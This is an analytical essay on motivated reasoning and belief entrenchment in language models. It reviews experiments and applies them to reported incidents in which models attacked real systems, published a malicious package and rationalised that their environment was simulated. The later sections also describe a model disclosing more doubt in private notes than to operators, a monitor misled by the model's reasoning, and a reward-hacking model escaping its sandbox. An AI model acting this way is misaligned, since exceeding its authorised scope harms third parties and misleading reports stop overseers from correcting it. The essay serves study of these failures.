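M = Σ(Δbᵢ − average Δb)(bᵢ − average b) ÷ Σ(bᵢ − average b)².

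A positive score indicates what He and colleagues call belief entrenchment, in which high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, compared with the average change. Suppose a model answers four questions as follows.

| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 17% | −3 points |
| B | 40% | 39% | −1 point |
| C | 60% | 61% | +1 point |
| D | 80% | 83% | +3 points |

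The average starting probability is 50% and the average change is zero. The top of the fraction is 0.009 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.02, and the bottom is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.2, so the score is 0.1.

The effect that He and colleagues measured is for a single step of reasoning, so it can add up over many steps even if it looks small. If every step increased a belief's distance from 50% by a tenth, a model that started at 60% would reach about 66% after five steps and 76% after ten, without learning anything new.

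The study tested six models on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from prediction sites. The value questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For the third kind, the models decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. These are the scores for chain-of-thought reasoning without special instructions.

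| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All but GPT-4o's forecasting score differ significantly from zero. He and colleagues also tried telling models to consider that they might be wrong, which made almost no difference on average, and telling them to argue only for their existing view. Across all three set-ups, 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought scores were positive. The three negative scores all came from paper review under the instruction to stick to the existing view, which is odd, because that instruction should have made entrenchment worse.

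A positive score is not always a fault. If an underconfident forecaster says 60% about events that happen 80% of the time, and thinking takes her to 70%, her score is positive but her forecasts have improved. In the forecasting questions, however, models and set-ups with higher scores also made less accurate predictions, which suggests that most of the entrenchment there was not of this useful kind. He and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a link between higher scores and inaccuracy in paper review, and value questions have no correct answers to check against.

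A second model assigned the probabilities as it read the reasoning step by step. It was told to give its own view as an independent observer, so the probabilities partly measure how persuasive the reasoning was to a reader. One-sided reasoning would raise them even if the first model's confidence had stayed the same. The second model's ratings agreed well with those of two human raters, but each person rated only about 20 problems.

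### Confident first answers

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, on multiple-choice questions. They used the probabilities each model gave to the options without any reasoning to determine which answer it favoured and how strongly. Then they let the model reason and answer again.

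In the main analysis, which tested Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, when the model had a strong initial preference, its reasoning tended to be shorter and to argue for one answer, with less about why the others were wrong. The reasoning also supported the model's first choice more often. When Mistral was initially confident in a wrong answer, reasoning seldom led it to the correct one.

This pattern could also have a benign cause, since models are usually more confident about easy questions, which need only a short argument. In a second experiment that addresses this better, Wan and colleagues gave one model the reasoning that another had written, choosing cases where that reasoning supported a different answer from the reader's own first choice. Readers with strong preferences followed the other model's reasoning in 38% to 51% of cases, and readers with weak preferences in 57% to 83%.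 But a confident reader should be harder to persuade, and the figures don't show how often the reader was right to resist.

Reasoning helped far more on algebra problems, raising OLMo2's accuracy from 24% to 53% and Llama3's from 29% to 48%. On the common-sense questions, Mistral's accuracy fell slightly, from 71% to 69%. Wan and colleagues think reasoning helps less when a question depends on what a model recalls, because the model's preference can influence what it recalls. When they supplied the relevant facts for one set of questions, two of the three models gained more from reasoning, but OLMo2 gained slightly less.

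### When a new fact overturns the answer

In both of these studies, the model mostly reasoned about information it already had. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested how models respond to a decisive new fact. Their benchmark concerns defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until an exception turns up. In a simplified example, kitylus are normally atool and Deraw is a kitylu, so Deraw is presumably atool. If the model then gets a message that Deraw is an exception, it should withdraw that conclusion. The words are invented so that models cannot rely on memory, and a program works out the correct answer after each message.

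Sadhu and colleagues took the moments when a model believed the conclusion and compared two kinds of new information:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting information − accuracy after undermining information.

The study measured this gap in default reasoning, as in the kitylu example, and in inheritance reasoning, where a property passes from a category to its members unless something blocks it.

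| Model | Extended reasoning | Gap, default reasoning | Gap, inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | No | 0.09 | 0.25 |

In default reasoning, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5% of the messages that undermined its conclusion. The two rows for Qwen3-32B are the most informative comparison because they show the same model with thinking off and on. Thinking almost eliminated the gap. In default reasoning conversations where the correct answer changed, it also reduced the share in which the model kept its first answer from 48% to 3%.

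GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, yet its gap in default reasoning was as large as Qwen's without thinking. When the researchers asked what effect an undermining message had on the conclusion, it correctly answered "weakening" 95% of the time, but it changed its answer only 20% of the time. This resembles the cases in which a model states a correct conclusion but doesn't act on it. However, GPT-5-mini readily revised its answers in inheritance reasoning, so it doesn't have a general problem with revision. It may have interpreted "weakened" as less certain but still likely, while the benchmark required it to give up the conclusion.

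"Confirmation bias" may also be too specific a name for what the gap measures. A model can answer correctly after supporting information by repeating the answer it has just given, but after undermining information it has to change that answer. A model that tends to repeat its last answer, or that handles exceptions poorly, would therefore show a large gap without favouring its belief in any deeper sense. To separate these explanations, the researchers would also need to examine cases where a model first believes a conclusion is false and then learns that it is true.

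The order of the questions also changes the result. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the message first and the conclusion second, the gap rose from 0.67 to 0.82 for Qwen3-32B without thinking and from about zero to 0.26 for one Gemma model.

### Does more reasoning entrench or correct?

These results conflict less than they seem to. A plausible rule is that reasoning corrects a belief when a step can visibly fail, and entrenches it when arguments are easy to find and hard to check. In the benchmark with invented words, a careful model can go through the rules one by one and discover that its last answer no longer follows. In algebra, a wrong step leads to a contradiction or to an answer that isn't among the options. On a question of values, a model can keep finding arguments for the view it already holds without meeting such a failure. Consistent with this, entrenchment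 was worse on ChangeMyView than in forecasting for every model and every instruction.

Training may also matter more than the type of question. DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, was significantly less entrenched than the other models. Qwen's thinking mode comes from similar training. Models that learned to reason this way often stop and reconsider, but the three small models Wan and colleagues studied had little training to do so. Still, one model's score is weak evidence, and He and colleagues say they did not study this kind of reasoning systematically. GPT-5-mini also shows that such training does not guarantee less entrenchment.

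Having a second copy of the model argue the other side did not reliably help either. He et al. report less entrenchment overall with such debates, and entrenchment scores in forecasting were often below zero. In their paper-review results, however, the average score was about 0.14 with debate, compared with 0.06 for a single chain of thought.

### Questions about the model's own situation

None of these experiments asked a model where it was, what the date was or whether its targets were real. Such questions partly resemble tasks with checkable answers and partly resemble questions of opinion. A model can check whether a certificate's fingerprint matches the published one. But a model that suspects a simulation can explain away almost any result, which makes the question more like one of opinion. This fits the behavior of the research model, which read unambiguous signs of the real internet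 correctly but usually went wrong when the evidence was mixed.

The source of the first belief may matter too. Some of the items by Sadhu and colleagues rank their sources, and a model should keep information from a higher-ranked source when a lower-ranked one contradicts it. Developers train models to follow a similar ranking for instructions, in which the operator's prompt outranks anything that arrives through a tool. This protects a model from harmful instructions on a web page. But if a model applies the same ranking to facts, it will trust a statement in the prompt that there is no internet, even when a website is responding to its requests. It would then keep its first belief because of where that belief came from, and less because it had written explanations for it.

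The Martingale Score could also miss the error that matters most here, a general lean towards "simulation". Suppose reasoning raises a model's estimate that it is in a simulation by 15 percentage points, whatever the estimate was before. The slope of the line is then zero, and so is the score, although the model is violating the martingale property. To detect this lean, researchers would need the before-and-after comparison that follows from Dorst's objection.

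They would also need a mix of real and simulated environments that matches the model's starting probability, because its average confidence should stay level only across such a mix. In an environment with a real internet connection, even a perfect reasoner should become more confident on average that the environment is real, because most of what it finds will be true. Anthropic's figure of 75% wrong conclusions comes from replays of one deliberation in one real environment. It shows how often the research model went wrong there, but not whether the model would be as likely to mistake a simulation for the real internet.

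## Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

A model that leans towards "simulation" might have learned the habit in training, or it might favour that answer because it lets the model continue its task. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic listed "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment failures behind the incidents, though it said only that the models "may have interpreted" evidence in a way that preserved their belief. On 9 September, Anthropic called the failure "biased reasoning" without explaining the change. Anthropic claims less by using the newer term, but the September report still mentions the research model's "drive to complete its task".

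If the model has a bad habit of assuming it is in a simulation, developers could correct that by teaching it how often it really is in one. But a model that wants to continue would probably find another reason to do so once the simulation argument stopped working.

### As far as reason permits

Later researchers have mostly started from the account in Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda defined a motive as any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning turns out, including the wish to get the answer right. People are less prone to several common errors if they learn, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify their judgement to others. Telling them afterwards makes no difference.

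Kunda argued that people who want a particular answer try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". But their wish affects which memories they search for and which rules they apply to the evidence. Someone who hopes to do well at university may remember her successes more readily than her failures, then work out a theory about why her personality suits her to study. She feels objective because she has reasons, and doesn't notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

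In one study that Kunda reviewed, people read about research finding either that caffeine promoted a disease or that it protected against it. Heavy caffeine consumers were harder to persuade of the first finding, and light consumers of the second. These readers also listed fewer strengths in the research and rated its methods as less sound. They could still tell the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones, but they gave the strong parts less credit than other readers did.

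Kunda's description fits the research model quite well. The model deliberated at length, and according to her review, people often think harder about issues that affect them but may still be biased. The model also accepted the evidence when all of it was unambiguous. Similarly, Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload its package by the original route after a tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. But a reasoner with a strong expectation and no wishes would also resist mixed evidence and accept overwhelming evidence.

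### A second look at bad news

Kunda's critics had been making this kind of objection since the 1970s, and it also applies to the best-known later experiments. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez reported that people check unwelcome results more strictly than welcome ones. In one experiment, described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told people they were testing for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some people that a test strip would change colour if they were healthy, and others that it would change if they had the deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip and waited. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People for whom an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before they accepted the result.

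In another of their experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it damning. People who liked him kept turning over cards, looking for something nice to say. According to Decision Science News, people who disliked him stopped after a few.

Both results can be explained without assuming that people wanted a particular conclusion. Suppose that 5% of people have the deficiency and that the test is wrong 10% of the time. Someone with a good result is then about 99% likely to be healthy, while someone with a bad result is only about 32% likely to be ill. Even a doctor who doesn't care about the patient has reason to check the bad result. Similarly, someone who dislikes a student may already think he isn't very bright, and would then need fewer cards to be sure of it.

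Kunda accepted that many individual studies were open to this objection. She replied that people's wishes explained all the results at once, while her critics needed a new assumption about people's prior beliefs for each study. She also cited experiments in which people changed their attitudes to fit something they had just done, but not if they had taken a tranquilliser, which suggested that an unpleasant feeling was involved. That evidence is now somewhat weaker, because it came from research on cognitive dissonance, whose main laboratory method did poorly in the 39-laboratory replication.

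Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, made the objection more precise by looking at two common experimental designs. In one, researchers describe the same study as reaching either a politically welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, much as Lord, Ross and Lepper did with the death penalty. In the other, they attribute the same information to the reader's own party or to its opponents. Both designs vary more than whether the reader wants to believe the information. A conservative may find a liberal conclusion less likely as well as less pleasant, and may have reasons for trusting the other party less. If readers' judgements differ, researchers therefore can't tell whether the cause was the readers' wishes, their prior beliefs or their trust in the source.

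*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a December 2025 review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, still lists this as one of the field's main unsolved problems. It describes the basic effect as very robust, since researchers have found it repeatedly with different topics and methods. But they have mostly replicated the pattern of judgements, which both explanations predict.

Hutmacher and colleagues describe a recent attempt to separate beliefs from wishes. Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of an invented study, and some did so without knowing its result. Both their beliefs and their wishes influenced the ratings. But people may support a policy because they think it works, or persuade themselves that it works because they support it, so asking two questions may not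 fully separate beliefs from wishes.

### Changing the stakes

A cleaner approach is to keep the evidence the same and change what depends on the conclusion. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which could be followed by an electric shock or a loss of money. Across five experiments with 1,714 participants, people were less likely to identify the threatening patterns correctly, especially when the patterns were more ambiguous. Paying people more for correct answers helped only when extra effort made a pattern clearer.

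That is good evidence that wishes can distort judgement, since people have no prior political opinions about a pattern. But the effect disappeared when people stood to gain money instead of losing it, which suggests that anxiety was an important cause. This makes the comparison with language models harder, because finishing a task looks more like a gain than an escape from a shock, and nobody has established that a model feels anything like anxiety.

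In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) varied when people acquired a motive. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which you receive information shouldn't affect your final belief. But a motive can only influence how you read the evidence that comes after it, so learning your side early should have a bigger effect than learning it late.

Little and Nunnari's first study used real American ballot propositions. Participants learned which party's politicians supported a proposition either before or after they read reasons for or against it. An endorsement from their own party moved them more than twice as much as a favourable reason did, but it had no greater effect when it came first. In the second study, people were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Those arguing in favour were more likely to say they would vote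 for it than those arguing against, by about 7% when people learned their side only after reading the information and by nearly 12% when they knew it from the start.

An agent is closer to the people in the second study than to ordinary voters. It receives its task at the start and reads everything else while trying to complete it. When it writes several paragraphs on why it may go ahead, it is arguing for one side, as they were. The participants had no personal stake in the side they drew, so a model might show the same effect without caring about anything the way people do.

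Researchers could fairly easily adapt this design by showing a model the tool outputs from one of the incidents and asking how likely it is that the internet is real. One version would give the model the task before the outputs, and another would give it after them. If the task makes "simulated" a more attractive answer, the model should rate a real internet as less likely when the task comes first. The experiment would also need a control with a harmless task in the same two positions, because models can be sensitive to the order of a text for reasons unrelated to goals.

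### What a model could want

Kunda deliberately left open how motives are represented in the mind, so her definition can apply to a model without assuming that the model has feelings. Applying it means testing whether the model's conclusions depend on what those conclusions allow it to do.

The most plausible motive is a tendency to finish the task. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so it should strengthen whatever in the model leads to success. In its August post, Anthropic described an extreme case, a model it had trained on 80 environments with flaws that let models earn the reward by cheating. The model showed a "strong motivation to achieve high scores on tasks", and in simulated security exercises it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. So training can produce something that directs a model's actions much as a goal would. But this doesn't show that it distorts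 how the model reads evidence, because a model could also read the evidence correctly and attack anyway.

Psychologists disagree about whether a goal like this is the kind that drives motivated reasoning. Some think people engage in it mainly to protect their self-image. On this view, a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee because drinking it is part of who she is. If so, the comparison with models is weaker. But Hutmacher and colleagues also cite evidence of similar biases in abstract learning tasks that have nothing to do with the self, though the causes there may be different.

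Researchers could test whether the wish to continue affects a model's judgement by reversing the rules of a simulated exercise while keeping the evidence the same.

| Rule given to the model | Prediction if it wants to continue | Prediction if it just expects simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only simulated systems | Concludes that the systems are simulated | Concludes that the systems are simulated |
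| Attack only real systems | Concludes that the systems are real | Concludes that the systems are simulated |

The rule must not give the model evidence about whether the systems are real. An operator who writes "attack only real systems" has presumably supplied some, so the model could reasonably infer that the systems are real. The researchers could avoid this by telling the model that a coin toss decided which rule applied. Both causes could also contribute, in which case the reversed rule would make "simulated" less common without eliminating it.

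Anthropic's reports describe no such experiment. The incidents are a rough substitute, because different beliefs were convenient in different runs. Mythos 5 could justify its attack by deciding that the internet was simulated. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real but decided that it had permission. Each model arrived at a belief that let it proceed, as you would expect from motivated reasoning.

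The way these runs were found makes the comparison much less informative. Anthropic was looking for cases in which a model had broken into real systems, so a run in which the model reached the inconvenient conclusion and stopped before doing any harm would not be among the four incidents. The selected runs would therefore contain mostly convenient conclusions even if the models' mistakes had been random.

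### The offer to quit

Anthropic came closer to changing the stakes when it added an instruction that let the research model end the task without penalty if a failure in its environment had made the task impossible. With this instruction, the model quit in every replay soon after finding that its target was gone. When the replay started later, while the model was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

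On a motivational reading, the model had been looking for an acceptable way to end its task. Without one, it had to keep searching for a flag, and believing that the systems were a replica made that search permissible. Once it could stop without failing, it no longer needed the belief. Anthropic concludes, more modestly, that the model was at least somewhat reluctant to attack systems that might be real.

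A simpler explanation for the replays in which the model quit is that it was following instructions. The new instruction described almost exactly what had happened to the model, along with what it could do about it, so a model that follows instructions well would quit even if it didn't want to avoid anything. The instruction also mentioned that environments sometimes fail, which was evidence that the missing target was a fault rather than something the model was meant to find again as part of the challenge. The experiment therefore changed the evidence along with the stakes, which is the problem Tappin and colleagues identified in experiments on people.

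A simple version of the motivational account doesn't easily explain the replays in which the model carried on. At the later point, the model could exit without penalty but didn't in 60% of replays. If it had adopted the belief in a replica only because it lacked an exit, most of these replays should have ended too. But the exit was only for an impossible task, and a model that had begun to think its target was somewhere inside the replica could sincerely believe that the task was still possible.

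The most useful result would be how likely the model thought the internet was to be real in each version, but Anthropic does not report this for this experiment. Anthropic could have asked the model just after it read the same evidence, with and without the offer. If the offer made the model more willing to say "real", that would be better evidence of a motive than the number of times it quit. The version without the offer would need a sentence saying that environments sometimes fail, so that both versions gave the model the same information.

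### Private answers

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5's answers depended on who would read them. It interrupted replays to ask the model whether its actions could cause real harm. The model answered that they could 13% of the time under ordinary conditions and 27% of the time when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back its concerns when it communicates with people, but says the effect is not large.

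If that is correct, the model was hiding something, which is different from motivated reasoning as Kunda describes it. Kunda's motivated reasoner has persuaded herself and would say the same thing in private. A model that admits more in private may have been less convinced by its own arguments than it appeared. It could also hide its view in some cases and persuade itself in others, since even in private notes it made no such admission 73% of the time.

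The difference could also come from the wording. People usually promise confidentiality when they expect a confession, so the model may have taken the promise as a sign that there was something to confess. The model has also learned from human writing that private notes are a place for doubts and loose speculation, while replies to an operator tend to be short and definite. Anthropic could test this by offering the same privacy when nothing harmful is happening. If admissions of possible harm still doubled, the wording would be the likely cause.

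### Asking why it continued

Mythos 5 did sometimes admit that its actions might be harmful, usually in hedged terms, such as a 10% chance that they were. Anthropic then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and wrote that its surroundings were certainly simulated and there was no risk. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

At action 81, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, the model called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. It added that its next step was only to register a throwaway account and that it would abort if it met identity checks that looked genuine. The point about the next step was fair, since registering an account does much less harm than publishing malware, but in the original run, the model went on to publish the package.

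Of Anthropic's follow-up questions, this one gives the strongest reason to suspect a motive. The model received no new evidence between its two answers. The only change was that its first answer had become hard to reconcile with what it was doing. It could have resolved the conflict by stopping, but it usually changed its estimate instead. Ordinary agreeableness doesn't explain this well, because an agreeable model should have responded to criticism by apologising and stopping.

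A model might change its answer even if it doesn't want to continue. The question "why are you proceeding?" calls for a reason that makes proceeding sensible, and the simplest one is that there is no danger. Models learn to write coherent text, so the model may have adjusted its estimate to fit the question's assumption that it was proceeding. It may also have made some of the original estimates carelessly and corrected them on a second look. To test these explanations, Anthropic could ask some copies "are you sure?" instead. It could also ask a model that had already stopped to explain its choice. If the pressure is only towards consistency, that model should raise its estimate of the danger to justify stopping.

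### What it would do if the target were real

Anthropic asked the research model whether it would still go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not attack a real target. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated or limiting what it did.

The two positions are compatible, even though these numbers look like hypocrisy. An actor can say he would never fire a real gun at a colleague and then fire a prop gun at her. If the model sincerely believed its targets were simulated, it had no reason to stop. In some of the 210 cases, the model also narrowed its scope, which is a reasonable response to doubt.

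The condition in the question was true, so under the rule the model had just stated, it should have stopped. Continuing was justified only if it had good grounds for thinking that the rule did not apply, which made this an obvious moment to check the evidence again. In one answer, it said it would stop at once if the host were real, then added that the host was inside an isolated challenge network, which was the assumption it needed to check. But people also fail to check assumptions that they have no wish to keep, and a model that had settled on "replica" hundreds of actions earlier might repeat the word out of habit.

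Anthropic found signs of rationalisation in the model's activations during ten of the 210 answers, but such signs are hard to interpret. We could learn more from the answers themselves if Anthropic had varied the order of the questions. It could have asked some copies of the model how likely the target was to be real before mentioning what would follow if it was, and asked others afterwards. A model that rationalises in order to continue its task should give lower estimates after it has committed to stopping for a real target.

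### Training a model to want something

Researchers can also create the motive and observe how it affects the reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used reinforcement learning to give it a habit, then added a list of principles to its prompt that required the opposite behavior.

Howe and Carroll's experiment had five settings. In one, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, the model gave advice on a choice, and they rewarded it for recommending the safe option, the risky one, the immediate payoff or the later one. The model wrote 16 answers to each training question, and the training pushed it towards the best-scoring answer and away from the worst. After up to ten rounds of training, they tested the model on new questions with the opposing principles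 in place.

As training progressed, the model followed the principles less and gave worse reasons for ignoring them. In one chain of thought, it concluded that writing a racist essay would benefit society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings rose in all five settings. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples and came within a point of Gemini's rating on 46 of them.

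The advice settings come close to the reversed-rules experiment. Howe and Carroll started with the same model and similar questions, rewarded opposite answers, and got arguments for opposite conclusions. The training must have determined which side the model argued for, because a general weakness in reasoning would not make one copy argue for caution and another for risk.

But a version of the earlier problem remains, because reward could have taught the model either to want the safe option to win or to believe that it is better. A copy that learned the second would discount the principles in its prompt because they conflicted with its beliefs. The ratings have a similar weakness. Gemini could see both the principles and the reasoning, so it may have rated reasoning as motivated largely because it led to a forbidden answer. Genuine reasoning and obedience did decline together, and the researcher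 who checked the ratings used the same scale.

The prompt may also explain part of the effect. In the advice settings, Howe and Carroll asked the model to say what it thought the right answer was before going through the principles, which invites it to defend that answer. They also tried telling the model simply to follow the principles. It then obeyed more often, but in most settings its obedience still declined with training and its motivated reasoning still increased, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment only once, on one small model, with training data that always conflicted with the later instructions. No company would train a product entirely on such data, and it is unclear how much a small proportion of it would matter.

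### Persuading the observer

The resulting arguments could mislead another model. Howe and Carroll used an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B as a monitor and asked it whether each answer obeyed the principles. They counted how often the monitor spotted a violation when it saw only the final answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. This became more common with training in every setting. When they used Gemini as the monitor, the reasoning misled it in at most two of about 60 cases.

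A model's reasoning can mislead even a stronger monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor had accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and that the activity was therefore allowed. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the messages, commands and outputs, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

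Kunda's motivated reasoner builds a case that would convince a dispassionate observer, and Mythos 5's case did convince the monitor. But a sincere mistake can be just as persuasive. If Mythos 5 had believed the situation was simulated purely out of habit, it would have written much the same things, and the monitor would probably have believed them too.

The chain of thought may also have been an accurate record of the model's reasoning. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the text does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model can faithfully write down a distorted argument that it relied on, or write a careful argument that played no part in its decision. More recently, *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses probes on the model's activations to detect motivated reasoning before and after the model writes its chain of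 thought. Detecting it beforehand would suggest that the model already favoured a conclusion when it began to write. Researchers would still have to change what the conclusion allows the model to do to learn whether the model favoured it because it wanted it or because it expected it to be true.

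## How actions already taken shape later judgement

Mythos 5 usually lowered its estimate of the danger when Anthropic asked why it was continuing, which suggests that what it was already doing influenced what it said about the facts. Psychologists have studied similar behavior in people under two names. In work on escalating commitment, they study why people put more into a course of action that is going badly, and in work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash, they study whether people change their opinions to match what they have done.

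### Staying with a failing choice

In 1976, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw had people play a financial executive who gave $10 million of research money to one of a company's two divisions. They then read how the division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Other participants read that a predecessor had made the first decision. As Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) recount in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, people were most likely to keep investing in a division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

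Money already spent is gone whatever you do next, so it shouldn't affect the second decision. But the result could have a sensible explanation. Someone who picked a division presumably thought it was the better one, and five poor years may not have changed her mind, whereas someone who inherited the choice had no such opinion.

The result has not replicated well either. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's replication atlas lists a failed replication by Białek and colleagues in 2021 and a mixed result from Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022. Research on escalation goes well beyond Staw's experiment, and Barkett and colleagues cite case studies of the Sydney Opera House, the Shoreham nuclear power plant and Denver's airport. These show that large organisations persist with troubled projects, but they don't explain why. It can also be reasonable to finish an over-budget project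 if the remaining cost is small compared with what the finished project is worth.

Pilots make a similar mistake, called plan-continuation error, when they carry on with a flight plan after conditions have made it unsafe. A typical case is a pilot flying by sight who continues into cloud. In a 2002 flight simulator study by Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare, pilots who met bad weather early in a flight flew further into it before turning back than those who met it late, and they also judged the conditions more optimistically. The more experienced pilots turned back sooner. If the effort already invested were the cause, pilots who met the weather late should have flown further into it, so at least part of plan continuation seems to come from misjudging the situation rather than from attachment to past effort.

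We also can't tell from persistence alone whether Mythos 5's earlier effort influenced its decision to continue. It took about 1,300 actions to publish its package, which resembles a classic case of escalation, but each new attempt to register an account could have looked worthwhile on its own because the model seemed close to finishing.

### Writing what you do not believe

In the best-known dissonance experiment, published in 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks were on a scale from −5 to 5. Those paid $1 gave an average rating of 1.35, and those paid $20 gave −0.05. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 reduced the conflict between what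 they had said and what they believed by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They had people write an essay against their own opinion, and either stressed that the writers were free to refuse or simply told them to write it. The researchers expected that people who felt free would change their opinions more, because they could not blame anyone else for what they had written.

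Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees. The original study they based theirs on had only ten people in each group and had reported a very large effect.

| What students wrote | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) |
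|---|---|
| Arguments for the unpopular policy, free to refuse | 2.60 |
| Arguments for the unpopular policy, told to write | 2.66 |
| Arguments on other topics, free to refuse | 2.14 |

Choice made no difference, although the students who could refuse reported feeling much freer. Writing the arguments had a small effect, of about half a point, and this part of the finding has held up.

It is less clear that discomfort caused the change. Students who argued for the unpopular policy felt more uncomfortable than those who wrote on other topics. But among those who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students supported the policy least. This is the opposite of what you would expect if discomfort changed their minds, though the students most opposed to the policy from the start probably also found the essay most unpleasant to write.

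Vaidis and colleagues say they can't rule out that the students persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. This would resemble the firefighter experiment, in which students who had explained a pattern held on to it more firmly. They also discuss self-perception, in which people infer their opinions partly from what they do. Someone who sees herself praising a dull task for $1 may conclude that she liked it. Neither process requires discomfort, so a language model could in principle do something like either.

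### Mythos 5's answers over the course of the run

Anthropic paused replays of the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of yes answers changed greatly during the run.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging possible real-world impact | What the model was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after about action 70 | Peak of about 88% | Had just committed to uploading the malicious package |
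| Until about action 170 | About 60% | Trying email providers |
| By action 250 | About 15% | Still trying email providers |
| Until about action 870 | Mostly 5% to 25% | Looking for a phone number and money, among other things |
| After the first context compaction | Near zero | Eventually publishing the package, around action 1,400 |
| Just after the second compaction, around action 1,690 | About 40% | Preparing another malicious package |
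| After that | About 30% | The same |

An answer counted toward these figures if it admitted that real impact was possible, so they don't measure how confident the model was that the internet was real. At action 81, the model put the probability that its target was real at only 5%.

The model admitted more danger once it had committed to a plan, and this early peak doesn't fit a simple dissonance account. If committing created a conflict that the model then had to explain away, you would expect it to admit less. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a similar question just before the model committed to the plan, and only 10% of answers acknowledged a possible impact. The obvious explanation for the rise is that the model now had a plan that could hurt someone.

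The fall to 15% could also be because the model was by then filling in sign-up forms. That is much less harmful than publishing malware, so a more relaxed answer about its current actions might be reasonable. But this can't explain why acknowledgements were near zero when the model published the package, which was the most dangerous part of the plan. When it did so, it had also seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

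Anthropic found that the model was only slightly less likely to acknowledge possible harm just after a dangerous action (13% of answers) than after other actions (17%). The steepest fall in the table came before the model had published anything. Both results make a need to justify harm a less natural explanation.

### A reminder and three turns

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued a course of action mainly because it had already started on it. To test this, Anthropic replayed the model's runs from points near its harmful actions, after inserting a user message saying that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope and that the model should leave every other system alone. Anthropic varied how many of the model's own turns came between this message and the start of the replay.

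| Model turns after the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A single turn removed over a third of the message's effect. The model is very unlikely to have lost track of the message, which was equally clear in every version, because three turns are very few in a run of nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic calls the drop a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. It suspects that the effect also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

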